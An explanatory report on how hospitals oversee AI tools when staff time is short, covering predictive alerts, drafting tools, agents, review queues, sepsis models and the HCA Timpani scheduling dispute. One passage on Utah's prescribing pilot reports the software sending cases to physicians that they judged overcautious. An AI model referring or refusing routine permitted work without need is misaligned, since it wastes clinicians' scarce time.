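# Monitoring and accountability for AI-assisted clinical work when staff are short of time

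## AI tools in clinical work and the people who work with them

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, to write up consultations, to plan appointments and operating lists and, increasingly, to carry out tasks in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts. The usual safeguard is for a clinician to check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Checking takes staff time, which is often a hospital's scarcest resource, so whether the safeguard works depends partly on the software and partly on staff workload.

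### Four kinds of tool

A predictive score is a model's estimate of a patient's risk, for instance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a fall or readmission. The EHR often displays it as an alert. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, counts both machine learning and older statistical models as predictive AI in its 2025 brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*. A score prompts staff to check on a patient sooner than they otherwise would, sometimes unnecessarily, but they still do all the clinical work.

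Generative tools write text. The most common is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Others draft discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages, or condense long charts. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, distinguish predictive models, which estimate how likely an event is, from generative ones, which create new text, images or audio. Clinicians who use drafting software type less but still have to read the drafts.

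Staffing and scheduling software forecasts demand and proposes where people and resources should go. It often uses a predictive model, but the output goes to a manager or a booking clerk, and a bad forecast can leave an operating theatre idle or a ward short of staff.

An AI agent carries out several steps of a task in other software, such as records or scheduling, without a prompt for each step. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) contrasts an older tool, which answers a request with a list of contacts, with an agent that pulls the contacts, phones the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free slot. This autonomy also changes the consequences of a mistake. If a scribe gets a drug name wrong, the result is an error in a note, but an agent working from the same transcript could prepare a medication order before a clinician intervenes.

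Product names are a poor guide to what AI tools do. Oracle Health's "Clinical AI Agent" for hospital nurses mostly does drafting and retrieval. Its functions are voice-operated charting, chart search and patient summaries, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*.

### One patient's stay

The following example uses an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia. Each percentage is the share of US acute care hospitals that reported that use of AI in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Few hospitals will use AI in all of these ways.

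In the emergency department, an ambient scribe (73%) drafts the patient's history from the conversation. The admitting physician corrects and signs the draft, and everyone who treats her afterwards reads it. A nurse manager receives a forecast of beds and workload, finds her a place on a ward and asks for an extra nurse overnight. AI is used for scheduling in 53% of hospitals, but the survey's examples are missed appointments and operating-theatre time, so the share with software for nurse rosters may well be lower.

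On the second night her risk score climbs (70%). The alert goes to the bedside nurse, who repeats the vital signs and calls the physician on duty. The physician either orders blood cultures and antibiotics or decides the alert was false. She then has a chest scan, which the radiologist receives with suspicious areas already marked (55%) before writing the report. At the change of shift, the incoming nurse reads a machine-written summary of the chart (33%) and uses it to plan the morning.

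The patient will need a wheelchair at home. An agent or a drafting tool can fill in the request for the insurer's advance approval (30%), which a case manager checks and submits. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) used the wheelchair order to explain why agents disappoint, since nurses, doctors and administrators all work on it and completing the form is only a small part of the job. The physician then edits and signs a drafted discharge summary (34%), which gives the patient and her family doctor her new medication list. Once she is home, a readmission-risk list (59%) prompts a care coordinator to phone her. When she writes with a question, a nurse revises a drafted reply (42%) and sends it.

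In total, this uneventful admission produced nine outputs. Physicians signed the note, the scan report and the discharge summary. The alert and the handoff summary did not require a signature, and the check on them was a nurse's attention.

### Clinician, hospital, vendor, regulator

The clinician receives the output and decides what to do about it. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, says clinicians are moving from making decisions to supervising automated ones, and compares this with how autopilots changed the work of airline pilots in the 1970s and 1980s. Pilots at first missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skill. Aviation needed research, redesign and new training to deal with these problems.

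Hospitals choose the tools, fit them into their routines and are supposed to monitor them. Of the hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 74% told ONC that more than one internal body was accountable for evaluating it. They most often named a dedicated committee (66%) and least often named IT staff (41%).

Vendors build and update the tools and have most of the knowledge about how they fail. For predictive models, the vendor is most often the hospital's EHR supplier. Generative tools come more often from other companies. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% told Richwine and colleagues that they used third-party products, and 61% that they used products from their EHR supplier.

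In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, and the states license the people who practise medicine. By Xu and colleagues' count, the FDA had approved over 1,000 AI-enabled devices by January 2025. An AI agent does not always fit clearly into either system. Utah is running a pilot in which software from a start-up, Doctronic, renews routine prescriptions for outpatients. State and federal law technically do not allow an AI program to do this. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements and that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

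### Approving, watching, auditing

With a clinician in the loop, an output takes effect only after a clinician approves it, as with the discharge summary above. Each output takes staff time to review, and unreviewed outputs wait. A looser arrangement lets the software act while a person watches and can stop it. This requires sustained attention, and being able to stop the software helps only if the person notices a problem in time. A still looser arrangement lets the software act and has someone audit its work afterwards, from a log or a sample. The hospital picks the sample, so it can keep the audit as small as it likes, but the audit finds errors only after they have reached the chart, the pharmacy or the patient.

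Hospitals can vary the level of human oversight by task. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a 2026 roadmap for kidney medicine, proposes explicit thresholds for each task to determine what an agent may do automatically, what a clinician must confirm and what the agent must hand over to a human. Under this proposal, an agent could monitor laboratory values or spot a missing test automatically.

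Under the Utah pilot's design, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. After that, the software sends renewals in that class straight to the pharmacy and refers doubtful cases to a physician. The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injectables. Once the first 250 renewals are done, a physician sees a case beforehand only if the software refers it, so the safeguard depends partly on how well the software identifies doubtful cases.

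### How many hospitals use these tools

The newest national figures come from the American Hospital Association's technology survey, which ran from April to October 2025. Richwine and colleagues analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals and weighted them to represent the country. About 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI. Generative AI (77%) was more common than predictive AI (69%) for the first time. Hospitals that reported at least one of the 16 listed uses reported 9.4 on average.

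Hospital use of generative AI roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. In the 2024 survey, Everson and colleagues found generative AI in 31.5% of hospitals, with another 24.7% planning to use it within a year. That count included only tools built into the EHR, and the comparable share for 2025 is 61%. The headline figure of 77% makes the growth look a little larger because it also includes tools that run outside the EHR.

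The figures for predictive AI also need careful comparison. ONC reported that the share of hospitals using predictive models built into the EHR rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, while the 2025 analysis gives 57%. The lower figure probably reflects a difference in method rather than a fall in use, because ONC excluded hospitals that answered "don't know" and the 2025 analysis counted them as non-users. The figures for scheduling, 67% and then 53%, have different denominators. The 67% is a share of hospitals with predictive AI, and is equivalent to about 48% of all hospitals.

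Everson and colleagues found that hospitals that thoroughly evaluated their predictive models locally were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already. In the 2025 data, small rural "critical access" hospitals trail others in predictive AI but do not lag significantly in generative AI, so some of them are getting drafting tools without much earlier practice in overseeing models.

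In these surveys, one person answers for each hospital, and an AI scribe on trial with ten doctors counts the same as one in every consulting room. That person also cannot report tools that staff use without approval. Figures for individuals are lower, with 57% of physicians and 41% of nurses using AI tools for work, according to a 2026 Elsevier report cited by TechTarget. The hospital survey has no category for agents. *AI Can Diagnose, Prescribe, and Decide. Is it Time to Replace Clinicians?* (Wicklund, 2025) repeats a figure that 27% of organisations already use "agentic" AI, which comes from a survey by Blue Prism, an automation vendor.

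### What agents do in practice

The better evidence on agents is qualitative. Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, led from Stanford University, interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop AI, install it in health systems, or use it as clinicians. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the team coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one described them as "0% autonomous". The researchers conclude that hospitals and clinics seldom let the tools most often labeled "agentic" act on their own.

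The interviewees did not agree on what an agent is. Developers talked about planning, memory and the use of other software, while people closer to the wards meant a workflow with fixed steps. They agreed much more that agents are useful for documentation, billing, scheduling and insurers' approvals, where a mistake does less harm. One interviewee described a use closer to treatment, an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they change. Interviewees had both legal and technical reasons for holding back. A professor of medicine said that a multi-agent system, when asked which clinical trials a given patient could join, listed four on some runs and none on others.

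Twenty interviews cannot establish how often anything happens. Most participants came from universities, technology companies or academic hospitals, and the study lists only two as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. The researchers did not observe the systems in use. The study is good evidence of how builders and early adopters understand the limits on agents, but it provides little evidence about community hospitals at night.

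Later evidence mostly agrees with it. Xu and colleagues searched the literature and industry sources up to October 2025 and listed 29 agents. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine had early tests, simulations or observational claims, and none had been evaluated in a prospective study of its effect on care. The review included only agents under human oversight, so it could not have identified any that work alone. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* (June 2026) reports that agents at Ochsner Health continuously review the patient lists of primary care practices and that Duke Health intends to use agents for cardiology scheduling. Seattle Children's has an assistant that recommends the next test or dose from the hospital's own protocols. Wicklund's article on it has a headline about replacing clinicians, but reports that clinicians there must review and sign off what the assistant produces.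 *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) points out that there are still few published accounts of how anyone governs such systems after launch.

Utah's AI prescribing pilot is the hardest case for the interview finding that agents rarely act alone, because the state designed it to end in autonomy and opened it just after the interviews finished. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that five months in, physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to physicians. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. In six to seven of every hundred requests, therefore, the software recommended renewal but the physician wanted more information.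 Physicians also judged 31% of the referrals overcautious. The state's Medical Licensing Board, which says it learned of the agreement only after the fact, asked in April 2026 for the pilot to stop. In the spring of 2026 it was still true that agents rarely acted alone, but in Utah this depended on a review phase that the pilot is designed to end.

### More output, the same staff

Software can produce more drafts, alerts and proposed actions by running more often, but staff get more time to check them only when a hospital hires people or reduces their other work. If a ward physician gets 30 outputs in a shift and spends two minutes on each, checking takes an hour. With 90 outputs, the physician needs three hours, or has only forty seconds for each if checking is still limited to an hour. One of the researchers whom Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed thought that "verification is probably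 a bigger bottleneck than generation". Xu and colleagues expect physicians who are short of time to show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. A hospital also has most reason to buy the software when its physicians are short of time. The chart doesn't show whether a physician read a note or only skimmed it before signing.

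## What capacity means and how hospitals measure it

Capacity is the amount of work that staff, beds and equipment can handle in a given period at an acceptable standard. The definition includes a standard because, if quality is ignored, it is nearly always possible for a busy ward to take one more patient or a tired physician to sign one more draft. Review capacity is the staff time available for checking AI output.

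The roster is a poor measure of both nurses' workload and the attention they have to spare. For example, a hypothetical ward with 24 patients and four nurses has a nominal staffing of one nurse to six patients. If six of those patients are ill enough to need twice as much nursing as the rest, the workload equals that of 30 ordinary patients, and the staffing adjusted for illness is one nurse to 7.5 patients. Neither ratio measures how much attention a nurse has left after her current tasks. She might have fifteen minutes in the hour at 3 a.m. and none at 8 a.m., when medicines, breakfasts and the doctors' round coincide, although the nurses and patients are the same.

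Checking an AI alert uses this leftover attention, and when the alert arrives matters as much as how much attention is left in total. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Hagland (2026) interviewed Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, a US nursing organisation. Goettl wants a working triage nurse to take part whenever a hospital redesigns emergency triage. A specialist in nursing software can explain how an alert moves through the record, but the triage nurse knows what happens when it appears halfway through assessing a patient.

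### Ratios, acuity scores and time stamps

A nurse-to-patient ratio is convenient for laws and union contracts because it is easy to count and hard to dispute. But a newly qualified nurse counts the same as one with ten years' experience, and a patient waiting for a lift home counts the same as one on a ventilator.

An acuity score corrects for differences between patients. In a typical scheme, each patient gets points for needs such as frequent observations, intravenous drugs or help with eating, and the total converts into nursing hours. Many hospitals now have software calculate the score from the EHR. Advisory Board (2024) reports a survey of more than 2,300 nurses by National Nurses United, a US union, in which half said their employers used such algorithms. Of those, 69% said the computed score differed from their own assessment. The respondents were union members, and a disagreement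 does not establish who was right. A plausible source of error is that the scores depend on nurses charting in real time. Nurses chart late on bad shifts, when the ward needs more of them, so the score can understate how ill patients are and how many nurses are needed.

Time stamps come closest to measuring attention. The EHR keeps an audit log, a time-stamped record of what a person or system viewed, changed or approved. A hospital can use the log to estimate how long an alert waited before someone opened it, how long a nurse spent on documentation and how much of each hour looks free. The time that looks free is hard to interpret, because a ten-minute gap between entries could be a rest, a conversation with a frightened family or a resuscitation in the next room.

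Some computer work also happens outside the log. In a survey of 1,919 clinicians, reported in Black Book Research's press release *Clinicians Have Become Healthcare's Human Middleware* (2026), 61% said they kept side notes or unofficial task lists and 49% said they checked insurers' websites outside the clinical workflow. The firm points out that assessments of hospital software often leave out such work, because the transaction is complete on the screen even when it took a clinician a lot of effort.

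### Command centres

A command centre brings together capacity measures from across the hospital, usually in one room with a wall of screens. Cleveland Clinic built a virtual one with the data company Palantir to track open beds, available operating rooms and staffing levels. Command centres are meant to help managers see and clear blockages early, so that patients wait less and come to less harm.

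The most careful evaluation, *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023), examined Bradford Royal Infirmary in northern England, which introduced its command centre in 2019. The centre's software updates displays every three minutes with the hospital's overall capacity, the state of the emergency department, transfers, outstanding discharge tasks and deteriorating patients. The study followed about 204,000 emergency admissions from January 2018 to August 2021 and looked for changes at each stage of the programme. It did the same for Calderdale and Huddersfield, a nearby hospital trust of similar size that had no command centre.

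Deaths at Bradford fell from 1.5% of emergency admissions before the programme to 1.1% in its last phase. They also fell at the comparison site, Calderdale and Huddersfield, from 3.3% to 2.9% over the same months. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the two sites' changes was within the margin of error in every phase. Mebrahtu and colleagues also modelled only the arrival and activation of the screens, leaving out the wider reorganisation of patient flow that had begun a year earlier, and found no significant effect on any of their safety measures. Infections after surgery did not change either.

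Readmissions within 72 hours are the best evidence in the centre's favour. They fell from 8.2% to 6.9% at Bradford and rose from 2.5% to 4.5% at the comparison site, Calderdale and Huddersfield. But much of that contrast comes from a sudden rise at the comparison site in 2019, which may have had unrelated causes, and Bradford's improvement started with the reorganisation, before the screens were installed. The pandemic also began soon after the centre went live in December 2019, which makes the later results hard to interpret. Related work by the same team found no improvement in measures of patient flow, which a command centre should improve first.

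Other accounts are more favourable. Mebrahtu and colleagues cite preliminary reports from Johns Hopkins Hospital that emergency patients got a bed 3.5 hours sooner, but note that such reports do not come from systematic studies. The review *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* finds strong support for centralised systems but calls the literature sparse. It includes a New York emergency department where the average stay fell from 6.69 to 4.75 hours after a new information system was introduced, though such a system is smaller in scope than a command centre. That result came from a before-and-after comparison, and Bradford's mortality figures are a good reason to distrust such comparisons. *Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres*, a survey of research on patient-flow centres, also found little published information about their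 effect.

The Bradford result is not very surprising if staff rather than information limited capacity. A display can help a manager find an empty bed an hour earlier, but the patient who fills it still needs a nurse who has time to care for them.

### Load and waiting time

The leftover attention of staff becomes more useful as a measure when a hospital compares it with the work that AI tools send them. The comparison gives the load on a reviewer:

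load = outputs per hour × minutes per review ÷ review minutes available per hour

The ward physician in the earlier example has 30 AI outputs to review in a shift, at two minutes each. If the shift lasts 12 hours and the physician can spare 15 minutes of every hour for reviewing, the outputs average 2.5 an hour and take five of those 15 minutes, a load of 33%. With 90 outputs, reviewing would take all 15 minutes, a load of 100%.

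It would be natural to think that anything below 100% is manageable. The simplest model of a queue shows why it is not. The model has one reviewer, outputs that arrive at random, and reviews that vary randomly in length around an average S. (Strictly, the lengths follow an exponential distribution, under which a half-finished review has as long to go, on average, as a new one.) Call the average time from an output's arrival to the end of its review W. A new output finds some number L of others in front of it, on average, and each takes S to clear, so

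W = S + L × S

The average number in the system is also equal to the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there, a result known as Little's law. So L is the arrival rate times W. Since the arrival rate times S is just the load, the equation becomes W = S + load × W, and therefore

W = S ÷ (1 − load)

An output's total time in the system is twice its review time at 50% load, five times at 80%, and twenty times at 95%. At 100%, the queue keeps growing.

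The physician has only a quarter of each hour available for review, so a two-minute review takes eight minutes of clock time. With 72 outputs in a twelve-hour shift, the load is 80%, and the physician finishes each output an average of 40 minutes after it arrives. Adding 14 outputs over the shift raises the load to about 95% and quadruples the average delay to 160 minutes.

Real wards differ from the model. Laboratory results and drafts arrive in bunches, which makes waiting worse, and staff take urgent items first, which protects some outputs but makes others wait longer. Most importantly, people under pressure usually review faster instead of letting the queue grow. If the physician cuts each review from two minutes to one, the load halves, the backlog disappears, and the audit log looks like that of a well-staffed ward. A short queue is therefore evidence of enough capacity only if the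 reviews still meet an acceptable standard.

### What a prediction is worth to a busy team

Hospital staff may not have time to act on every alert, but developers usually describe a predictive score's accuracy as if they will. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 inpatients, 65 will deteriorate. The model flags 180 patients and 12% of the alerts are correct, so it identifies about 22 of the 65 and misses the other 43. The response team has time to see 50 patients. If it picks from the flagged patients at random, it will reach about six of the 65 (12% of 50) and visit about 44 patients who did not need it.

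Without the model, a team that chose 50 inpatients at random would find about three, so the model has added roughly three patients from a list that contained 22. The team would reach 12 if it could see 100 patients, or if it still saw 50 but the share of correct alerts doubled. If it could see all 180 patients with alerts, it would reach all 22. Any staff beyond that would gain nothing from the model, because the other 43 patients never set off an alert. Sorting the alerts by risk would help the small team, but even a perfect sort could not take it past 22. These limits don't depend on anything unusual about the software. To work out how many patients a model will help it reach, a hospital needs to know how many patients its team can see as well as how accurate the model is.

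Sepsis prediction is the best-documented real case. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of EHR software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Researchers outside the company then tested the model on their own patients, a process called external validation. The best-known external validation came from the University of Michigan in 2021 and found that the model performed poorly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counts several external validations with poor results. One reason it suggests is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a physician who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection.

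The usual summary of such tests is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside researchers measured values for Epic's first model from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports that performance across Epic's models was lower and more variable in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

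Epic has since replaced that model. The second version came out in November 2022 and trains on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems while the old one ran silently in the background. The new version performed better at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the alert threshold was set so that each model caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old. A team with a fixed number of visits could therefore reach nearly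 twice as many patients with sepsis.

The capacity problem remains, and it differs greatly between hospitals. The table combines the rates Wong and colleagues measured with the invented team's 50 visits, chosen at random from the alerts. All figures are per 1,000 encounters.

| Health system | Sepsis cases | Patients flagged | Sepsis cases among them | Reached in 50 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
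| University of Michigan | 41 | about 190 | 25 | 6–7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | about 150 | 38 | 13 |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | about 85 | 21 | 12–13 |
| MetroHealth | 18 | about 55 | 11 | 10 |

At MetroHealth the team could see nearly everyone on the list and would need a better model to do much more. At Michigan the same team would reach only about a quarter of the flagged patients, so extra staff would help immediately. These figures are rough because encounters are spread over months and many are short emergency visits. They also make the model look slightly better than it is, because the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count result, who made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases.

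Counting patients also understates how many alerts nurses see, because the model recalculates each score every 15 minutes and one patient's score can cross the threshold repeatedly. Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately, checking whether sepsis followed within four hours, and found that staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one true case. They recommend silencing repeat alerts, and they simulated a version that suppressed further alerts for eight hours after each one.

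Delay can also make sepsis alerts less useful. In the cases the model caught, its alert preceded the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis by a median of 7.1 hours at Michigan but only 1.4 hours at Emory. If alerts at Emory waited in a queue for 160 minutes, the average for the physician at 95% load, clinicians would already have acted on their own suspicions in more than half of those cases. Any sensible hospital would put a sepsis alert ahead of a draft letter, but the alert would still have to wait until someone had time for it.

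### Timpani and the measurement of staff

Scheduling software turns an estimate of capacity into a roster, so errors in the estimate carry over into the shifts people work. The most disputed example is Timpani, which HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed with Palantir. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*, the software combines a profile of each nurse's skills and preferences with a forecast of patient numbers to generate a schedule, which a manager then reviews. HCA said in 2023 that this cut the time spent making schedules from 10 to 20 hours a month to one hour. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) reports that Timpani met 98% of nurses' requests for days off.

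Nurses have given a very different account. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). It opens with a composite character, a nurse who spends all week failing to find anyone who can override the scheduling system, then arrives for a shift she had asked not to work. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), nurses told the researchers that Timpani had given them six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift badly short of staff. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that a team in Nashville controlled the schedule, that nobody at his hospital could change it, and that staff could reach the team only through the app.

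Wells and Park ran eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 more. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, which campaigns against the software. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the tool's effect, and that nursing leaders in its hospitals can change or override schedules. Wells and Park say they can't tell how common the nurses' experiences are. Their evidence does show that such experiences happen, or at least that nurses describe them independently of management.

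HCA and its nurses disagree partly because they measure different things. *Wired* also interviewed HCA nurses, and Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises what they said. HCA told the magazine that Timpani schedules nurses on 1% of the days they ask to have off. A nurse in Missouri said that within a year essentially everyone at one hospital had to work a day they had asked to have off. Both claims could be true, because HCA's figure is a share of requested days and the nurse's is a share of staff. Someone who requests 50 days off in a year, with a 1% chance of losing each, has about a 40% chance of losing at least one. For nearly everyone to lose one, the hospital's rate would still have to be well above HCA's average, which it could easily be, since that average covers roughly 130 hospitals.

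Measuring experience presents the same difficulty. Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, wrote that more than 98% of Timpani's schedules include a mix of skill and experience. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, recalled recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior. If each schedule Schlosser counted covers a unit for several weeks, it could have an excellent mix overall and still include shifts like Retzloff's.

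The accounts of who has the final say over schedules may also be compatible. HCA has described managers reviewing schedules since 2023. Nurses told *Wired* that some local managers could edit them at first, but that problem shifts now go to a central team for appeal. National Nurses United goes further and says Timpani removes local managers from staffing decisions. Who has the final say matters for measuring capacity because Timpani forecasts demand 30 days ahead, while the charge nurse on the day knows which patients have become sicker since.

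A shift can have the right total staffing but at the wrong hours. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports that Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Sarasota, criticized the software at a protest in Tampa in December. She said it had reduced the number of nurses who start a shift and created partial shifts for agency staff at hours when the department did not need them, with gaps when it was busy. A union survey of 256 Timpani users also linked the software to understaffed shifts and a poor mix of skills. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) notes that the union was negotiating contracts with HCA, with bargaining just starting at 18 hospitals, so it had an interest in the result. HCA says it is a misrepresentation to claim that the tool exists to cut staffing at patients' expense, and Palantir has called the union's earlier claims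 baseless.

HCA could resolve much of this with its own records, by comparing planned staff, actual staff and patients' needs for each shift before and after Timpani was introduced. The union says HCA has refused its requests for information. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager, has sued HCA, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about Timpani and that it routinely deleted the data behind the schedules, which prevented audits. HCA had not yet answered in court when *Wired* reported the case. Until someone outside the company and the union sees shift-level data, the effect on wards is unknown. For now, HCA's claim that Timpani saves managers time is more believable than its other claims, because HCA was well placed to observe the time saved.

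Wells and Park also question the premise that hospitals must ration nurses because there are too few. They point to more than 7 million licensed nurses in the United States and blame cost-cutting instead. That figure doesn't prove their case, because a nurse can hold a licence without wanting a hospital job on the pay and conditions available. But a hospital's capacity does depend partly on its budget decisions, even when it uses software to spread nurses more efficiently.

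### Work that leaves no record

Retzloff's shifts with four junior colleagues are a good test of the concept of capacity. She said she had to delay care for the sickest patients to guide less experienced nurses through milder cases. The roster listed five nurses and the record showed that her own patients got their care late, but neither showed the help she gave. Without that help, the ward would have done less work at an acceptable standard.

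Other nurses recognise the problem. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by the market-research firm Black Book. In the survey, 59% said individual metrics don't show teamwork, and 56% said managers treat AI output as objective when it lacks context. To avoid negative flags, 52% had changed when they documented care or the order in which they gave it. If this is common, the time stamps hospitals rely on partly reflect nurses' efforts to avoid flags.

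The survey supports the claim that many nurses have this experience, but its exact percentages should be treated as rough estimates. Even a random sample of 202 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and TechTarget's account gives no sampling method. Nurses with a grievance about AI may have been more likely to respond. The answers are also impressions, and a nurse can feel that a dashboard misses her teamwork without knowing what it contains.

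Ben Spears, who leads Timpani's development at HCA, acknowledged that nurses who take extra shifts or move to help another unit often go unnoticed, and said the software could identify them. That would be an improvement, but extra shifts and transfers already appear in the roster, unlike ten minutes spent turning a colleague's patient. Nurses in a survey for McKinsey's *Reimagining the nursing workload* estimated that they spent about 2% of a shift teaching peers and students, or some 14 minutes in 12 hours. The figure excludes shifts with a formal teaching role, and because it is an average, it doesn't show how much teaching nurses do on a night with four beginners.

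A little unrecorded work can matter a great deal when the load is already high. The physician with 72 outputs a shift had 15 spare minutes an hour and a load of 80%. Suppose the log shows those 15 minutes as free, but the physician spends three of them helping a colleague. That leaves 12 minutes for 12 minutes of reviews, so the load is 100% and the queue no longer settles. A manager working from the log would still see a fifth of the physician's review time as spare and might reasonably switch on another AI tool.

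Asking staff, or having an observer follow them for a few shifts, would give a better estimate of spare time than subtracting the recorded tasks from the hour. But it would be slower and more expensive, and staff may behave differently when someone is watching. Relying on recorded tasks can change their behavior too. In Black Book's survey, 51% of nurses said managers use AI-derived data for performance reviews or coaching. A nurse whose review depends on her time stamps has a reason to finish her own tasks before helping anyone else, which would improve her figures but could leave the ward with less capacity than before.

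## Whether AI tools save staff time

The usual argument for AI in a short-staffed hospital is that it does some of the work and leaves staff with more time. This eases the shortage only if the tool saves more time in producing the work than staff spend checking, correcting and explaining it, and if the time left over goes to care rather than to extra tasks.

### The time balance

For a single task, the first condition is a subtraction:

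time saved = time to do the task unaided − (checking + correcting + explaining)

Explaining AI-written text is the part of the work that is easiest to overlook. For example, a patient may call because they are confused by a sentence the nurse would never have written herself. Much of this work isn't recorded in the EHR, and neither are the side notes that clinicians told Black Book Research they keep.

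Suppose a nurse answers 100 patient messages a week at four minutes each, or 400 minutes. Her clinic then starts using an AI tool to draft replies. She needs a minute to read each draft and check it against the chart. If the draft is usable, she spends another minute correcting it and, on average, half a minute explaining it later. A usable draft therefore takes 2.5 minutes and saves her 1.5. An unusable draft adds a minute to the usual four, because she still has to write the reply from scratch.

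If 60 of the 100 drafts are usable, she gains 90 minutes and loses 40, a net saving of 50 minutes a week. If only 20 are usable, she gains 30 minutes and loses 80, a net loss of 50 minutes. She breaks even at 40 usable drafts. The result depends heavily on how fast she can reject a bad draft. If rejecting one took only ten seconds, she would save about 17 minutes even with 20 usable drafts.

The second condition concerns the 50 minutes the nurse gains in the good case. She could spend that time with patients, or a manager could fill it with 14 more messages, at her new average of 3.5 minutes each. More patients would then get an answer, but the nurse would be as busy as before and would have 14 more drafts to check.

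### Drafted replies to patients

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies, most of them simulations. In three pilots with live messages, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts, a smaller share than the hypothetical nurse needs to break even.

Two of the live pilots measured time. Garcia and colleagues gave drafts to 162 clinicians, who used 20% of them on average. The time they spent reading and writing messages did not change. The nurse in the invented example would have lost time at that rate of use, so the clinicians probably dismissed unwanted drafts quickly. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer replies. Both pilots used GPT-4, now an old model, and a better one might produce more usable drafts.

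*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on messages from a large rural health system. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the work as an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, but nearly all of those were used as training data. The tests used three sets of 100 to 300 messages, and the large commercial models were tested only on the set of 100, which was partly synthetic to protect privacy.

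Seegmiller and colleagues compared each AI draft with a reply a clinician had written to the same message. A second AI model, which agreed with human annotators 96% of the time, matched the two texts sentence by sentence and estimated how much of the draft the clinician would delete and how much they would add. The best commercial model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing the themes of a good reply. About 20% of its draft matched what the clinician wrote, and the draft covered about 43% of the clinician's reply. The researchers combined these shares into one score and concluded that the draft would reduce editing by about 26%.

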